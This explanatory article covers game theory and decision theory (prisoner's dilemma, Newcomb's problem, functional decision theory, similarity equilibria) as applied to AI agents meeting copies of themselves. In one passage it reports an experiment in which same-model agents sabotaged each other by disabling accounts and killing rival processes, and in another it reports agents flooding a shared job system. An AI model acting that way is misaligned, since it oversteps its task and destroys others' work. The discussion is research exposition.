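# How AI agents coordinate with copies of themselves and with dissimilar agents

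## What makes two AI agents copies, and why does it matter in a game?

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task for a person or an organisation with little supervision, taking actions such as searching the web, writing code, sending messages or buying things. Most agents today are built on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. Users tend to choose from the few most capable models, so agents working for strangers often run on the same one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Nearly all of them relied on three families of models: GPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google.

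Two AI agents are *copies* if they are running instances of the same model weights, the numbers set during training. An agent facing a copy can guess what the other will do by asking what it would do in the other's place, while a person facing a stranger can only go by what people in general do. The agent can do this because the same trained network will produce the other side's answer. Whether it helps to face a copy depends on the situation. Three small games from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, cover most of what follows.

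### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or to defect. They choose at the same time, once, and cannot talk. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the payoffs their customary names: temptation (5) for defecting alone, reward (3) for mutual cooperation, punishment (1) for mutual defection, and "sucker" (0) for cooperating alone. Any four numbers in the same order produce the same dilemma. Their sizes matter only when a player assigns probabilities to the other's choice.

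If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row gets more by defecting in both cases, so Row does not need to guess what Column will do. Game theorists say that one strategy *strictly dominates* another when it does better whatever the other player does. Column's position is the same as Row's, so defection dominates for Column too. Both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

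A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium. A player who switches from it to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to defection rises from 3 to 5. The two outcomes in which only one player cooperates are not equilibria either, because the cooperator can rise from 0 to 1 by defecting.

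Agents already get into situations like this. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents submitted jobs to a computer system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Each agent could improve its own chances by submitting more often, and the agents soon flooded the system. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

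Suppose that Row and Column are *exact copies*, with the same weights, prompt and context, and that chance plays no part in how they run. They must produce the same output, so one can't cooperate while the other defects, and the only possible payoffs are 3 each or 1 each. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) ask whether a player would defect knowing that both always make the same choice. The definition of Nash equilibrium holds one player's strategy fixed while the other considers a change, which is a strange assumption for exact copies. Defecting still gives Row a higher payoff in each column, though, so the dominance argument remains valid, and rival theories of rational choice lead to opposite choices.

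### Matching and differing

The prisoner's dilemma sets each player's interest against the other's. In the next two games the players want the same thing and can still fail to get it. In a *pure coordination game*, both earn 1 if they choose the same option and nothing otherwise:

| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row: heads | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row: tails | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a *divergence game*, both earn 1 if they choose different options:

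| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row: heads | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Row: tails | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

No option dominates in either game, because the best choice depends entirely on what the other player chooses. Each game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises (both heads or both tails in the first, one of each in the second). The players do not care which one they reach, so they cannot work out what to choose from the payoffs alone.

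With more options, divergence looks much easier than coordination. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) shows that a player who picks uniformly at random among *n* options can guarantee an average payoff of 1/*n* in the coordination game and (*n* − 1)/*n* in the divergence game, and that no strategy guarantees more. With ten options, the guaranteed average is 0.1 for coordination and 0.9 for divergence.

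Similarity between agents can reverse this ranking. The *agreement rate* of two agents is how often they give the same answer when each answers independently. It equals the product of the two agents' probabilities for each option, summed over all options. If a model says "heads" nine times in ten, two copies of it agree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Their average payoff is therefore 0.82 in the coordination game and 1 − 0.82 = 0.18 in the divergence game, where two fair coins would average 0.5. Two users who deploy the same deterministic algorithm on the same input have an agreement rate of 1, so they get the best possible payoff in a coordination game and the worst possible payoff in a divergence game.

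Agents can face divergence games in practical work. Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same time and had them build a computer game together. Each had to name its own branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, and 18 chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Ballestero and colleagues give a hiring example with higher stakes. Two firms recruit from the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive, and each firm's AI agent can study either the CVs or the cover letters, which are equally informative. If the agents study different sources, 73% of each firm's hires are highly productive. The share falls to 69% if they study the same source, because both agents then misjudge the same people.

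### What copies share and what can differ

Two copies have identical weights, so they share everything they learned in training, including knowledge, style, default preferences, and habits of reasoning about problems such as the prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so two copies with very different conversation histories still run on the same network.

According to Anthropic, one agent differs from another only in its context, its scaffolding and its underlying model, so agents with the same weights can differ only in the first two. Context is all the text the model receives as input, including instructions, a goal, stored memories and the conversation so far. Scaffolding is the surrounding software, which supplies tools and controls when the model runs. The difference between two agents can be as small as one text file. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents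 in Social Networks* (2026) used a framework called OpenClaw, which defines each agent by a folder of text files, with separate files for personality, operating rules, user and memory. In one experiment, every agent ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers changed only the personality file.

Random sampling can also make copies act differently. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Each piece drawn becomes part of the context for the next, so one early difference can change the rest of an answer. Exact copies therefore have the same odds of cooperating, but in any one game one may cooperate while the other defects.

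Copies of a model can have different goals, because the goal comes with the prompt, and this is the difference that matters most in a game. Anthropic tested this by having three instances of one model rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work, for instance by disabling accounts and killing rival processes. Identical weights did not prevent the conflict, but the habits in those weights apparently had a good deal to do with how it ended. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs finished in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

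### Degrees of likeness

Kundu and colleagues write that two language-model agents are exact copies only if they share the same base model, quantization (the rounding of weights that reduces the computing resources a model needs), orchestration and prompt. They consider encounters between exact copies rare in practice. Agents that are similar but not identical are much easier to find.

| Degree of likeness | What the two agents share | What can still differ |
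|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Weights, scaffolding, prompt and context | Random draws |
| Copy with another prompt | Weights | Prompt, goal, memory, scaffolding, random draws |
| Same model family, or overlapping training data | A developer's methods, or much of the training text | The weights themselves, and everything above |
| Independently built agents | Perhaps only the task | Nearly everything |

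*Dissimilar agents* are agents whose weights, training or design differ enough that knowing one's choice barely helps predict the other's. Models from rival companies may not be dissimilar in this sense. Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 language models to name any city, any colour, any flower and so on across twelve topics, with no reward for matching. Two copies of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time on average. Pairs of different models agreed 36% of the time, compared with 14% for pairs of people.

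How often copies agreed varied widely by model. Copies of Google's Gemma3-27B agreed 92% of the time, while copies of a small DeepSeek model agreed 28% of the time, less often than the average pair of different models. Being copies of the same model is a rough guide to how alike two agents will be, but predicting one agent's choice from the other's depends on how similarly they choose. Two copies with opposed instructions may act less alike in a particular game than two unrelated models with the same instructions.

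Researchers test agents in *self-play*, where an agent plays with a copy of itself, and in *cross-play*, where it plays with an agent trained or built separately. (In machine learning, self-play also means training an agent by having it play against copies of itself.) Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) contains both. For a week, the company ran a marketplace in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees. In the run that counted, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5 with a prompt based on an interview with its employee, and these copies struck 186 deals with each other on behalf of people who wanted different things. Parallel runs mixed in a weaker model from the same family, Claude Haiku 4.5. When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. Haiku was also the poorer negotiator, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect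 of dissimilarity.

Project Deal's organisers used only Claude agents in their pilot, so it cannot show how often copies meet in practice. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, gives a better indication. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, searched the self-introductions of 10,465 agents there for model names. They matched 1,014 agents to Claude and 82 to Gemini, the next largest family they could identify. If two agents met at random among the roughly 1,290 with an identified family, both would be Claude about six times in ten. This estimate relies on a keyword search and on the small, self-selected share of agents that named a model, and "Claude" covers several sets of weights. Still, it suggests that meetings within a family are ordinary on an open network. Some products create such meetings by design. Epoch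 AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that Claude Research coordinates multiple instances of Claude 4 on a single job. Those instances work for the same user, unlike strangers' agents on Moltbook.

### Coordinating without an agreement

Agents that can talk may make a deal, and agents that meet repeatedly can punish a defection later. Agents that can do neither have other ways to coordinate.

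- An agent can infer the other's choice from its own, or from what it would do in the other's place (*self-prediction*), which works only as far as the two decide alike.
- Both agents can pick the option that stands out to them, a *focal point*, as people do when they win the matching game by choosing heads.
- An agent can inspect the other, by reading its code or running a simulation of it, and make its own choice depend on what it finds.

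These routes suit different problems. A focal point solves the coordination game but doesn't help with the prisoner's dilemma, where both players can already see that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, but each player gains by defecting. Inferring the other agent's choice from one's own might help there, at least between close copies. Inspection works even between dissimilar agents, but it requires access to the other agent's workings, which the owner of a commercial agent has good reasons to refuse.

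## Should an agent cooperate with an exact copy of itself?

Two deterministic exact copies in a prisoner's dilemma will earn 3 each if they cooperate or 1 each if they defect, and philosophers have argued since 1969 about what one of them ought to do. In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, two players know that they reason the same way, but choose in separate rooms and cannot affect each other. Each wants only to maximize its own payoff.

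In *Metamagical Themas*, Douglas Hofstadter (1985) describes a similar game he ran with twenty friends in 1983. Each friend sent him one letter, C for cooperate or D for defect, which counted as that person's move against each of the other nineteen. The payoffs were the same 5, 3, 1 and 0, in dollars. If everyone sent C, each would get $57, and if everyone sent D, each would get $19. A lone defector would get $95. Of the first seven replies he reports, five were D, and one of the two people who sent C had tossed a coin.

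Hofstadter thought the defectors had missed a step. If reasoning dictates an answer, everyone who reasons well will reach it, just as schoolchildren in New Hampshire and California both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. So all rational players will send the same letter, and each only has to ask which letter is better if everybody sends it. He called players who think this way *superrational*.

Hofstadter's argument works only if every player is an ideal reasoner and the problem has a single rational answer. His friends, whom he considered very bright, gave two different answers. Exact copies of a deterministic program will make the same choice even if they reason badly, so they don't have to meet either condition.

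### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor who is right 99% of the time earlier predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. "One-boxers" point out that people who take only the opaque box nearly always get the million, while "two-boxers" point out that the contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes always brings an extra $1,000.

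David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner. In his version, each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other prisoner leaves the thousand alone. The other prisoner's choice takes the place of the prediction. Lewis considered this difference unimportant, because Newcomb's problem requires only that some process the agent cannot affect tends to match her choice. Nobody has to predict that choice in advance, or at all. His main example is a simulation, in which a replica of the agent faces a replica of her situation, and the other prisoner is a less exact replica.

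People rarely meet a good replica of themselves, but MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) observe in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that AI systems may do so often, because other parties can copy their source code or weights. Lewis would defect however similar the two players were, and however certain they were of making the same decision.

### Three ways to calculate expected utility

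The rival theories of rational choice agree that an agent should pick the act with the highest expected utility. To find it, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability if the agent performs the act, and adds up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* if *a*) × U(*o*)

Here *a* is an act, *o* an outcome and U(*o*) the value of that outcome to the agent. Topper (2020) explains in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that the theories disagree only about how to calculate the probability.

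- *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) uses P(*o* | *a*), the probability of the outcome given the news that the agent has done *a*.
- *Causal decision theory* (CDT) uses P(*o* | do(*a*)). The "do" means that the agent imagines setting its act to *a*, which changes the effects of the act and leaves everything else as it was.
- *Functional decision theory* (FDT) uses P(*o* | do(*f* = *a*)), where *f* is the output of the agent's decision function, the procedure that turns its beliefs and goals into a choice. The agent imagines that output changing wherever the function is running.

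The third and newest theory is functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed it under that name in *Functional Decision Theory*, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

An EDT agent cooperates because it treats its own choice as conclusive evidence of its twin's choice. It values cooperating at 3, the payoff when both cooperate, and defecting at 1, the payoff when both defect.

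A CDT agent starts from some probability *q* that the twin will cooperate. Its choice cannot causally affect the twin's, so it uses the same *q* to evaluate both options. Cooperating is worth 3*q*, and defecting is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*. Defecting is therefore worth 1 + *q* more, whatever *q* is. The agent can be sure that its twin will act as it does, expect both of them to defect, and still defect, which leaves the twins with 1 each.

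An FDT agent considers what would happen if its decision function returned "cooperate". The twin runs the same function on the same input, so both would cooperate and the agent would get 3. If the function returned "defect", both would defect and the agent would get 1, so it cooperates.

MacDermott and colleagues trace the difference between CDT and FDT here to two ideas of what it means to change a policy. Suppose a computer translates one piece of source code into a working program for each twin. A CDT agent thinks of its choice as altering the finished program on one machine, which would change only that twin's behaviour. An FDT agent thinks of its choice as altering what the source code translates into, which would change the behaviour of both twins.

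FDT also recommends cooperation in larger groups. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten agents that can each spend $1,000 to vote. Each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. If the agents know that they all follow CDT, each will vote only if it already expects the others to. Ten FDT agents all vote, because each knows that the others are working through the same decision.

### Two calculators and a lesion

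The FDT agent treats its own decision as settling its twin's choice, although no signal passes between them. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one display can infer that the other shows it too, because both displays depend on the same sum. When two systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. If both calculators also happened to be pink, that would be a mere correlation, because if one owner had bought a green calculator instead, the other calculator would still be pink.

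The philosopher John Leslie (1991) had a similar idea. He imagined an exact double in the other half of the universe, who was bound to throw a stone whenever he did. To have a bird killed there, Leslie only had to throw a stone at one here. He called this "quasi-causing" and thought it was just as good as causing for ensuring a result.

EDT and FDT agree about the twin but disagree about correlations that have another source. The standard example is the smoking lesion, set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless. A lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, while 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares give the problem the same probabilities as Newcomb's, so an EDT agent values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, and therefore refrains.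 CDT and FDT agents both smoke. The lesion doesn't compute anything about the agent's decision, so changing the decision wouldn't change the risk of cancer.

Defenders of EDT answer that an agent who notices her own craving already has the bad news, so smoking gives her no further evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this defense and advise philosophers to drop the example. They prefer a blackmail case, in which a homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor then sends her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. An EDT agent who gets the letter pays, because paying would prove that the house has no termites. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites. An EDT agent cooperates with its twin by the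 same reasoning that leads it to pay here, since in both cases it chooses the act that is evidence of a good outcome.

### When the other agent only probably matches

Suppose the agent believes that the other will match its choice with probability *p*, whichever choice it makes. Cooperating yields 3 after a match and 0 after a mismatch, so its evidential value is 3*p*. Defecting yields 1 after a match and 5 after a mismatch, so its evidential value is *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*. An EDT agent therefore cooperates when 3*p* > 5 − 4*p*, which means *p* must be above 5/7, or about 71%. For example, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8 when *p* is 80%, but the values are 1.8 and 2.6 when *p* is 60%.

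The threshold depends on the payoffs. In Lewis's version it is (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. That comes to 0.5005, so the theories disagree even when the other prisoner is a very poor replica. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the temptation to defect is much larger relative to the gain from mutual cooperation, so the replica has to be better for the theories to disagree.

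A CDT agent defects even when *p* is 1. *p* describes how the other's choice varies with the agent's own, but a CDT agent holds the other's choice fixed while it compares its options. It therefore compares 3*q* with 1 + 4*q*, neither of which depends on *p*.

The agreement rate of two language models should not be used as *p*. If two exact copies each cooperate with probability 0.9, by independent random draws, they agree 82% of the time, which is above 5/7. But if an agent knows about the 0.9, its own draw gives it no further information about the other's. The copy will cooperate with probability 0.9 either way, so the expected payoff is 4.6 for defecting and 2.7 for cooperating, and even an EDT agent defects. Lewis allows in a footnote that defecting can be rational on any theory if both players tend to choose at random.

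Exact copies share the decision about how to randomise. Topper notes that two agents with the same algorithm may both decide to toss a coin and then act differently, but they reach the decision to toss it in the same way. An FDT agent can therefore choose its probability of cooperating, *x*, knowing that its copy will use the same *x*. Its expected payoff, 1 + 3*x* − *x*², is highest when *x* is 1, so it always cooperates. Game theorists have also built partial similarity into definitions of equilibrium. How language models behave in such games is a separate, empirical question.

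### Dominance, and which twin does better

Lewis defends defecting with the dominance argument, which says that defecting gives the agent a better outcome whatever its twin does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this takes CDT for granted. It requires imagining that the agent's act changes while its decision function, and so its twin's act, stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for a sum that still equals 7336. If the agent's act and its twin's change together, cooperating gives the better outcome. Each decision theory has its own version of dominance, so dominance can't decide between them.

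Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, disagrees in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He writes that causal theorists imagine nothing impossible, because in the world they consider, the agent's decision function does produce the other act. That is a fair reply for Newcomb's problem, where a fallible predictor could have been wrong. It works less well for exact copies, because if one function gave two different outputs on the same input, the players would no longer be copies.

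Cooperating twins also earn three times as much as defecting twins, and Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this argument most. The traditional reply is that such problems reward irrationality. Cooperators get 3 and defectors get 1 because of what their opponents do, and defecting would earn more against either opponent. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that someone can design a problem to reward any bad rule, such as always picking the alphabetically first option. But a predictor who pays people for following that rule is rewarding how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box, for whatever reason. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival.

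Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes a variant of Newcomb's problem that he considers just as fair as the original. In "Newcomb's Revenge", a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new problem, but those who would have taken one box in the original leave with $1,000, while the rest leave with $1,001,000. By Yudkowsky and Soares's definition the case is unfair, because the money depends on behaviour in a different problem. A commenter on the post replied that in everyday life, people who are predictably trustworthy are often rewarded and rarely punished for it. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers in this field often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining performance.

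Part of the dispute is about whether the theories should evaluate acts or agents. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) separates the question of which act is right from the question of what sort of agent to be. He thinks defecting can be the right act even when being the sort of agent that cooperates is more beneficial, for example because others can tell what sort of agent one is. This distinction matters for AI because a developer who trains one set of weights causes all its copies to behave as they do. A developer who follows CDT and wants two copies to do as well as possible when they play each other will therefore train them to cooperate. The theories disagree only about what an instance already in the game should do.

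Schwarz would instead build agents that cooperate because they care about each other. If each twin values the other's payoff as much as its own, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to both, a mixed outcome 5 and mutual defection 2. Cooperation now dominates, so even a CDT agent chooses it. This works even if the players are not alike. But a selfish stranger can exploit such an agent by defecting while it cooperates, which leaves the agent's owner with 0.

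### Reasoning from an impossible premise

Suppose the twins' shared function outputs "defect". To evaluate cooperation, an FDT agent must ask what would happen if the function output "cooperate". But the output of a deterministic function on a given input is a mathematical fact, so the agent is starting from a premise that could not be true. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from such a premise. In Newcomb's problem, for example, it would follow from a different FDT output both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

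Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory method for this kind of reasoning, and they call this lack FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They point out that mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow if a conjecture were false, before anyone knows whether it is. Topper argues that every deterministic agent has a version of the difficulty. An agent that is going to choose *b* still has to consider what would happen if it chose *c*, although its program rules that out. However, CDT agents have a well-developed method for doing this, which FDT agents lack.

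Schwarz also asks why an agent should suppose anything impossible. It could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that cooperates in this situation, which is an ordinary possibility. This seems to be enough with an exact copy, because the other player is the same kind of agent. The problem is harder when the two programs differ, because the agent has to work out how much of the other's behaviour would change along with its own.

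### When do two systems compute the same function?

MacAskill imagines two calculators that are identical except that the second, from a foreign country, shows a minus sign whenever the first doesn't and omits it whenever the first does. If the sign means the same thing in both countries, the calculators compute different functions, but if it marks positive numbers in the foreign country, they compute the same function. He concludes that which algorithm a machine is running depends on how people interpret its outputs, so there is no definite answer to what an FDT agent should do either.

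The objection matters little for exact copies. They have the same weights and the same input, and "cooperate" and "defect" mean the same thing for both, so any sensible interpretation will treat them alike. The objection matters more for copies with different prompts, and more still for separately trained models that reason in similar ways. Abram Demski, a defender of FDT who replied to MacAskill in the comments, agrees that giving a good account of shared computation is a major challenge, but adds that anyone who explains minds in terms of computation needs one too.

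A related objection concerns predictions that don't involve simulating anyone. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor might only ask where people come from. MacAskill argues that an FDT agent would then have to treat the prediction as a mere correlation and take both boxes, even though reliable prediction was what made one-boxing attractive. Demski thinks that taking both boxes may be correct when the predictor's method is so crude. The objection matters for AI agents because someone could predict a copy's choice from a record of how the model usually behaves, without running the model again.

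### Bombs and blackmail

Some critics reject FDT because of its advice in other cases. Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse are less likely to receive the threat. Schwarz calls this insane, since the agent is already facing the threat. In MacAskill's example, an agent must choose between two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times simulated the agent long ago, and it put the bomb in the left box because the simulation chose the right. An FDT agent takes the left box, because if its function outputs "left", the simulation almost certainly chose left too, and there is no bomb.

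Demski replies that we should judge a policy by how well it does across all the possible cases. An agent that takes the left box saves $100 in all but one case in a trillion trillion. He compares complaining about the bomb to complaining about a good bet after losing it. MacAskill's principle is that an agent who is certain of each option's outcome should take the option with the best one.

Another of Schwarz's cases is closer to the subject of copies. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so under FDT he should have them and be miserable. The father is in effect an earlier copy of the son, who accepts misery for the sake of an existence he already has.

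An agent can reject FDT's advice in the bomb case and still cooperate with a twin. MacDermott and colleagues show that FDT combines two separate ideas. One is that an agent's choice settles what its copies do. The other is *updatelessness*, which means that the agent evaluates its options without taking into account what it has observed. Updatelessness leads the agent to choose the bomb. Players in the twin prisoner's dilemma observe nothing before they choose, so only the first idea matters there. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes the wider debate over FDT as an impasse, with each side holding on to its intuitions.

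### Playing against an agent that is not a copy

FDT doesn't make an agent generally cooperative. An FDT agent's decision affects only what depends on its own function's output, and an unrelated agent's choice doesn't depend on that output. The FDT agent therefore defects against a program that always cooperates, as well as against one that always defects. If it thinks an unrelated agent will cooperate with probability *q*, it compares an expected payoff of 3*q* from cooperating with 1 + 4*q* from defecting, as a CDT agent does, and defects. This holds even if the other agent is known to be generous or has the same goals as a copy would.

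An agent often will not know whether it is facing a copy. Suppose the other player runs the same function with probability *s*, and otherwise cooperates half the time regardless of what the agent does. Cooperating is then worth 3*s* + 1.5(1 − *s*), and defecting is worth *s* + 3(1 − *s*), so an FDT agent cooperates when *s* is above 3/7, or about 43%. At that point the other player matches its choice 5/7 of the time, the same threshold as before. If players of the other kind always defect, the threshold for *s* falls to 1/3. If they always cooperate, it rises to 1/2, because the agent gains more by exploiting them.

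## How alike must two agents be for cooperation to hold?

If two agents are not exact copies, how similar they must be to cooperate depends on the payoffs and on what the measure of similarity means. An agent that learns it is "70% similar" to its opponent should cooperate under one reasonable interpretation of that number and defect under another.

### Policies that receive a difference score

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) considers the problem from the perspective of the agents' owners. Two owners each submit a policy, a rule that will play a game such as the prisoner's dilemma for them. Before acting, each policy receives one number that measures how differently the two policies make this decision, and turns it into a probability of cooperating. The paper calls this set-up a *diff meta game*, with "diff" short for difference.

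An owner who submits a different policy changes the number the other policy receives, and so changes what that policy does. Twins in separate rooms don't affect each other this way. So even an owner who follows causal decision theory can have a reason to submit a policy that cooperates, and the dispute over what a twin should do doesn't arise.

In one of the paper's examples, each player either cooperates, which gives the other player 3, or defects, which gives themselves 1. Both get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each owner submits only a threshold for their policy. Each policy then receives a number, which is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. It cooperates if that number is no higher than its own threshold. If the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.75,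 the gap is 0.25, so the first policy cooperates 25% of the time and the second cooperates 50% of the time.

If both owners submit a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and both policies always cooperate. If one owner then lowers its threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1, so its policy defects 20% of the time and the other policy defects 10% of the time. The owner gains 1 × 0.2 and loses 3 × 0.1, so its average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. Raising the threshold above 1 only widens the gap. Neither owner can gain by changing its threshold, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. The width of the noise makes no difference, because the owners can scale their thresholds to fit it.

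In this example, when one policy moves slightly towards defection, the other moves half as far. That response is too weak to sustain full cooperation with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, where the temptation to defect is larger. An owner who lowered its threshold from 1 to 0.75 would raise its average payoff from 3 to 3.125. The highest threshold that both owners can submit in equilibrium with these payoffs is 2/3, at which each policy cooperates two-thirds of the time.

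Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that for any outcome that gives both players at least their *minimax payoff*, some difference measure makes that outcome an equilibrium. A player's minimax payoff is the most it can secure when the other player tries to minimize its payoff, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. The measure needs only two values, 0 if both owners submit the intended policies and 1 otherwise. Each intended policy plays its part in the outcome when the measure is 0 and punishes the other player when it is 1. Policies that can read each other's entire code support the same set of outcomes.

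The theorem allows odd outcomes. For example, if cooperating is worth 2 to the other player, one policy could always cooperate while the other cooperates only two times in three. This outcome relies on a measure that rates two different policies as alike and two copies of one policy as different, so it hardly measures likeness. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore require that the measure treat both players in the same way, that no policy look more similar to a given policy than its own copy does, and that a high reading give little information about the other policy. If each player's action also adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does, then any equilibrium gives both players the same payoff unless another equilibrium is better for both. Otherwise, the owner who was getting less could submit a copy of the other's policy. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 don't meet the fixed-amount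 condition, because Column's cooperation is worth 3 to Row if Row cooperates and 4 if Row defects.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium however similarity is measured, and learning agents may well end up in it. The 2022 experiments trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, in which each network's payoff was −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. The networks took turns improving their own payoffs against the other's current policy. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. Cooperating only with similar policies raises a network's payoff if the other network already does the same, but neither network stood to gain by starting.

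The result changed when the networks first went through an earlier stage of training, in which each learned to do well both against a copy of itself and against randomly generated policies. This taught them to cooperate at low difference scores and move towards defection at high ones. When pairs of these networks then trained against each other, they cooperated almost fully at first but quickly became less cooperative. Of the 28 runs, 26 settled on partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77.

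### The similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues build likeness into the definition of equilibrium. Suppose both players follow a strategy *s*, and one of them considers switching to another strategy, *t*. The number *b* is the probability, in that player's view, that the other will make the same switch. Otherwise the other keeps to *s*. The players are in a *similarity equilibrium* if no switch looks profitable on these terms:

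u(*s*, *s*) ≥ u(*t*, *b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *s*) for every alternative strategy *t*

Here u is the payoff to a player who uses the first strategy while the other uses the second. At *b* = 0 the other player never follows a change of strategy, as in the Nash equilibrium, so the two definitions agree whenever both players use the same strategy. At *b* = 1 the other player always follows, so a player compares only the outcomes in which both do the same thing, and the best of those is the equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma this is mutual cooperation.

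At intermediate degrees of likeness, the result depends on which switches a player considers. Take the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose that both players are cooperating. If one of them defects outright, it gets 1 with probability *b* and 5 otherwise, or 5 − 4*b* on average. This is less than the 3 it gets by cooperating when *b* is above 1/2, so a likeness above 1/2 is enough to rule out outright defection, though not necessarily other switches.

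But a player can also defect occasionally. If it defects one time in a hundred, it gains 2 each time, which adds 0.02 to its average. With probability *b* the other player also defects at this rate, and the first player then loses 3 one time in a hundred, so its average loss is 0.03*b*. The first player comes out ahead unless *b* is at least 2/3. Occasional defection is harder to deter because the players randomise separately, so their defections rarely coincide.

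The same reasoning applies to mutual defection. A player who cooperates one time in a hundred loses 1 on those occasions, and with probability *b* it gains 4 on the occasions when the other cooperates. This is worth doing when *b* is above 1/4, so mutual defection is an equilibrium only up to that value. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only when *b* is at least 2/3. Between those values, each player cooperates with probability (4*b* − 1)/(1 + *b*).

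| Similarity *b* | How often each player cooperates | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | Never | 1 |
| 0.4 | 43% | 2.10 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 2.56 |
| 0.6 | 88% | 2.86 |
| 2/3 or more | Always | 3 |

The cooperation rate at *b* = 0.5 is two in three, the same as in the threshold game, where if one policy moves slightly towards defection, the other moves half as far. The noisy difference score in effect gives the owners a similarity of 1/2.

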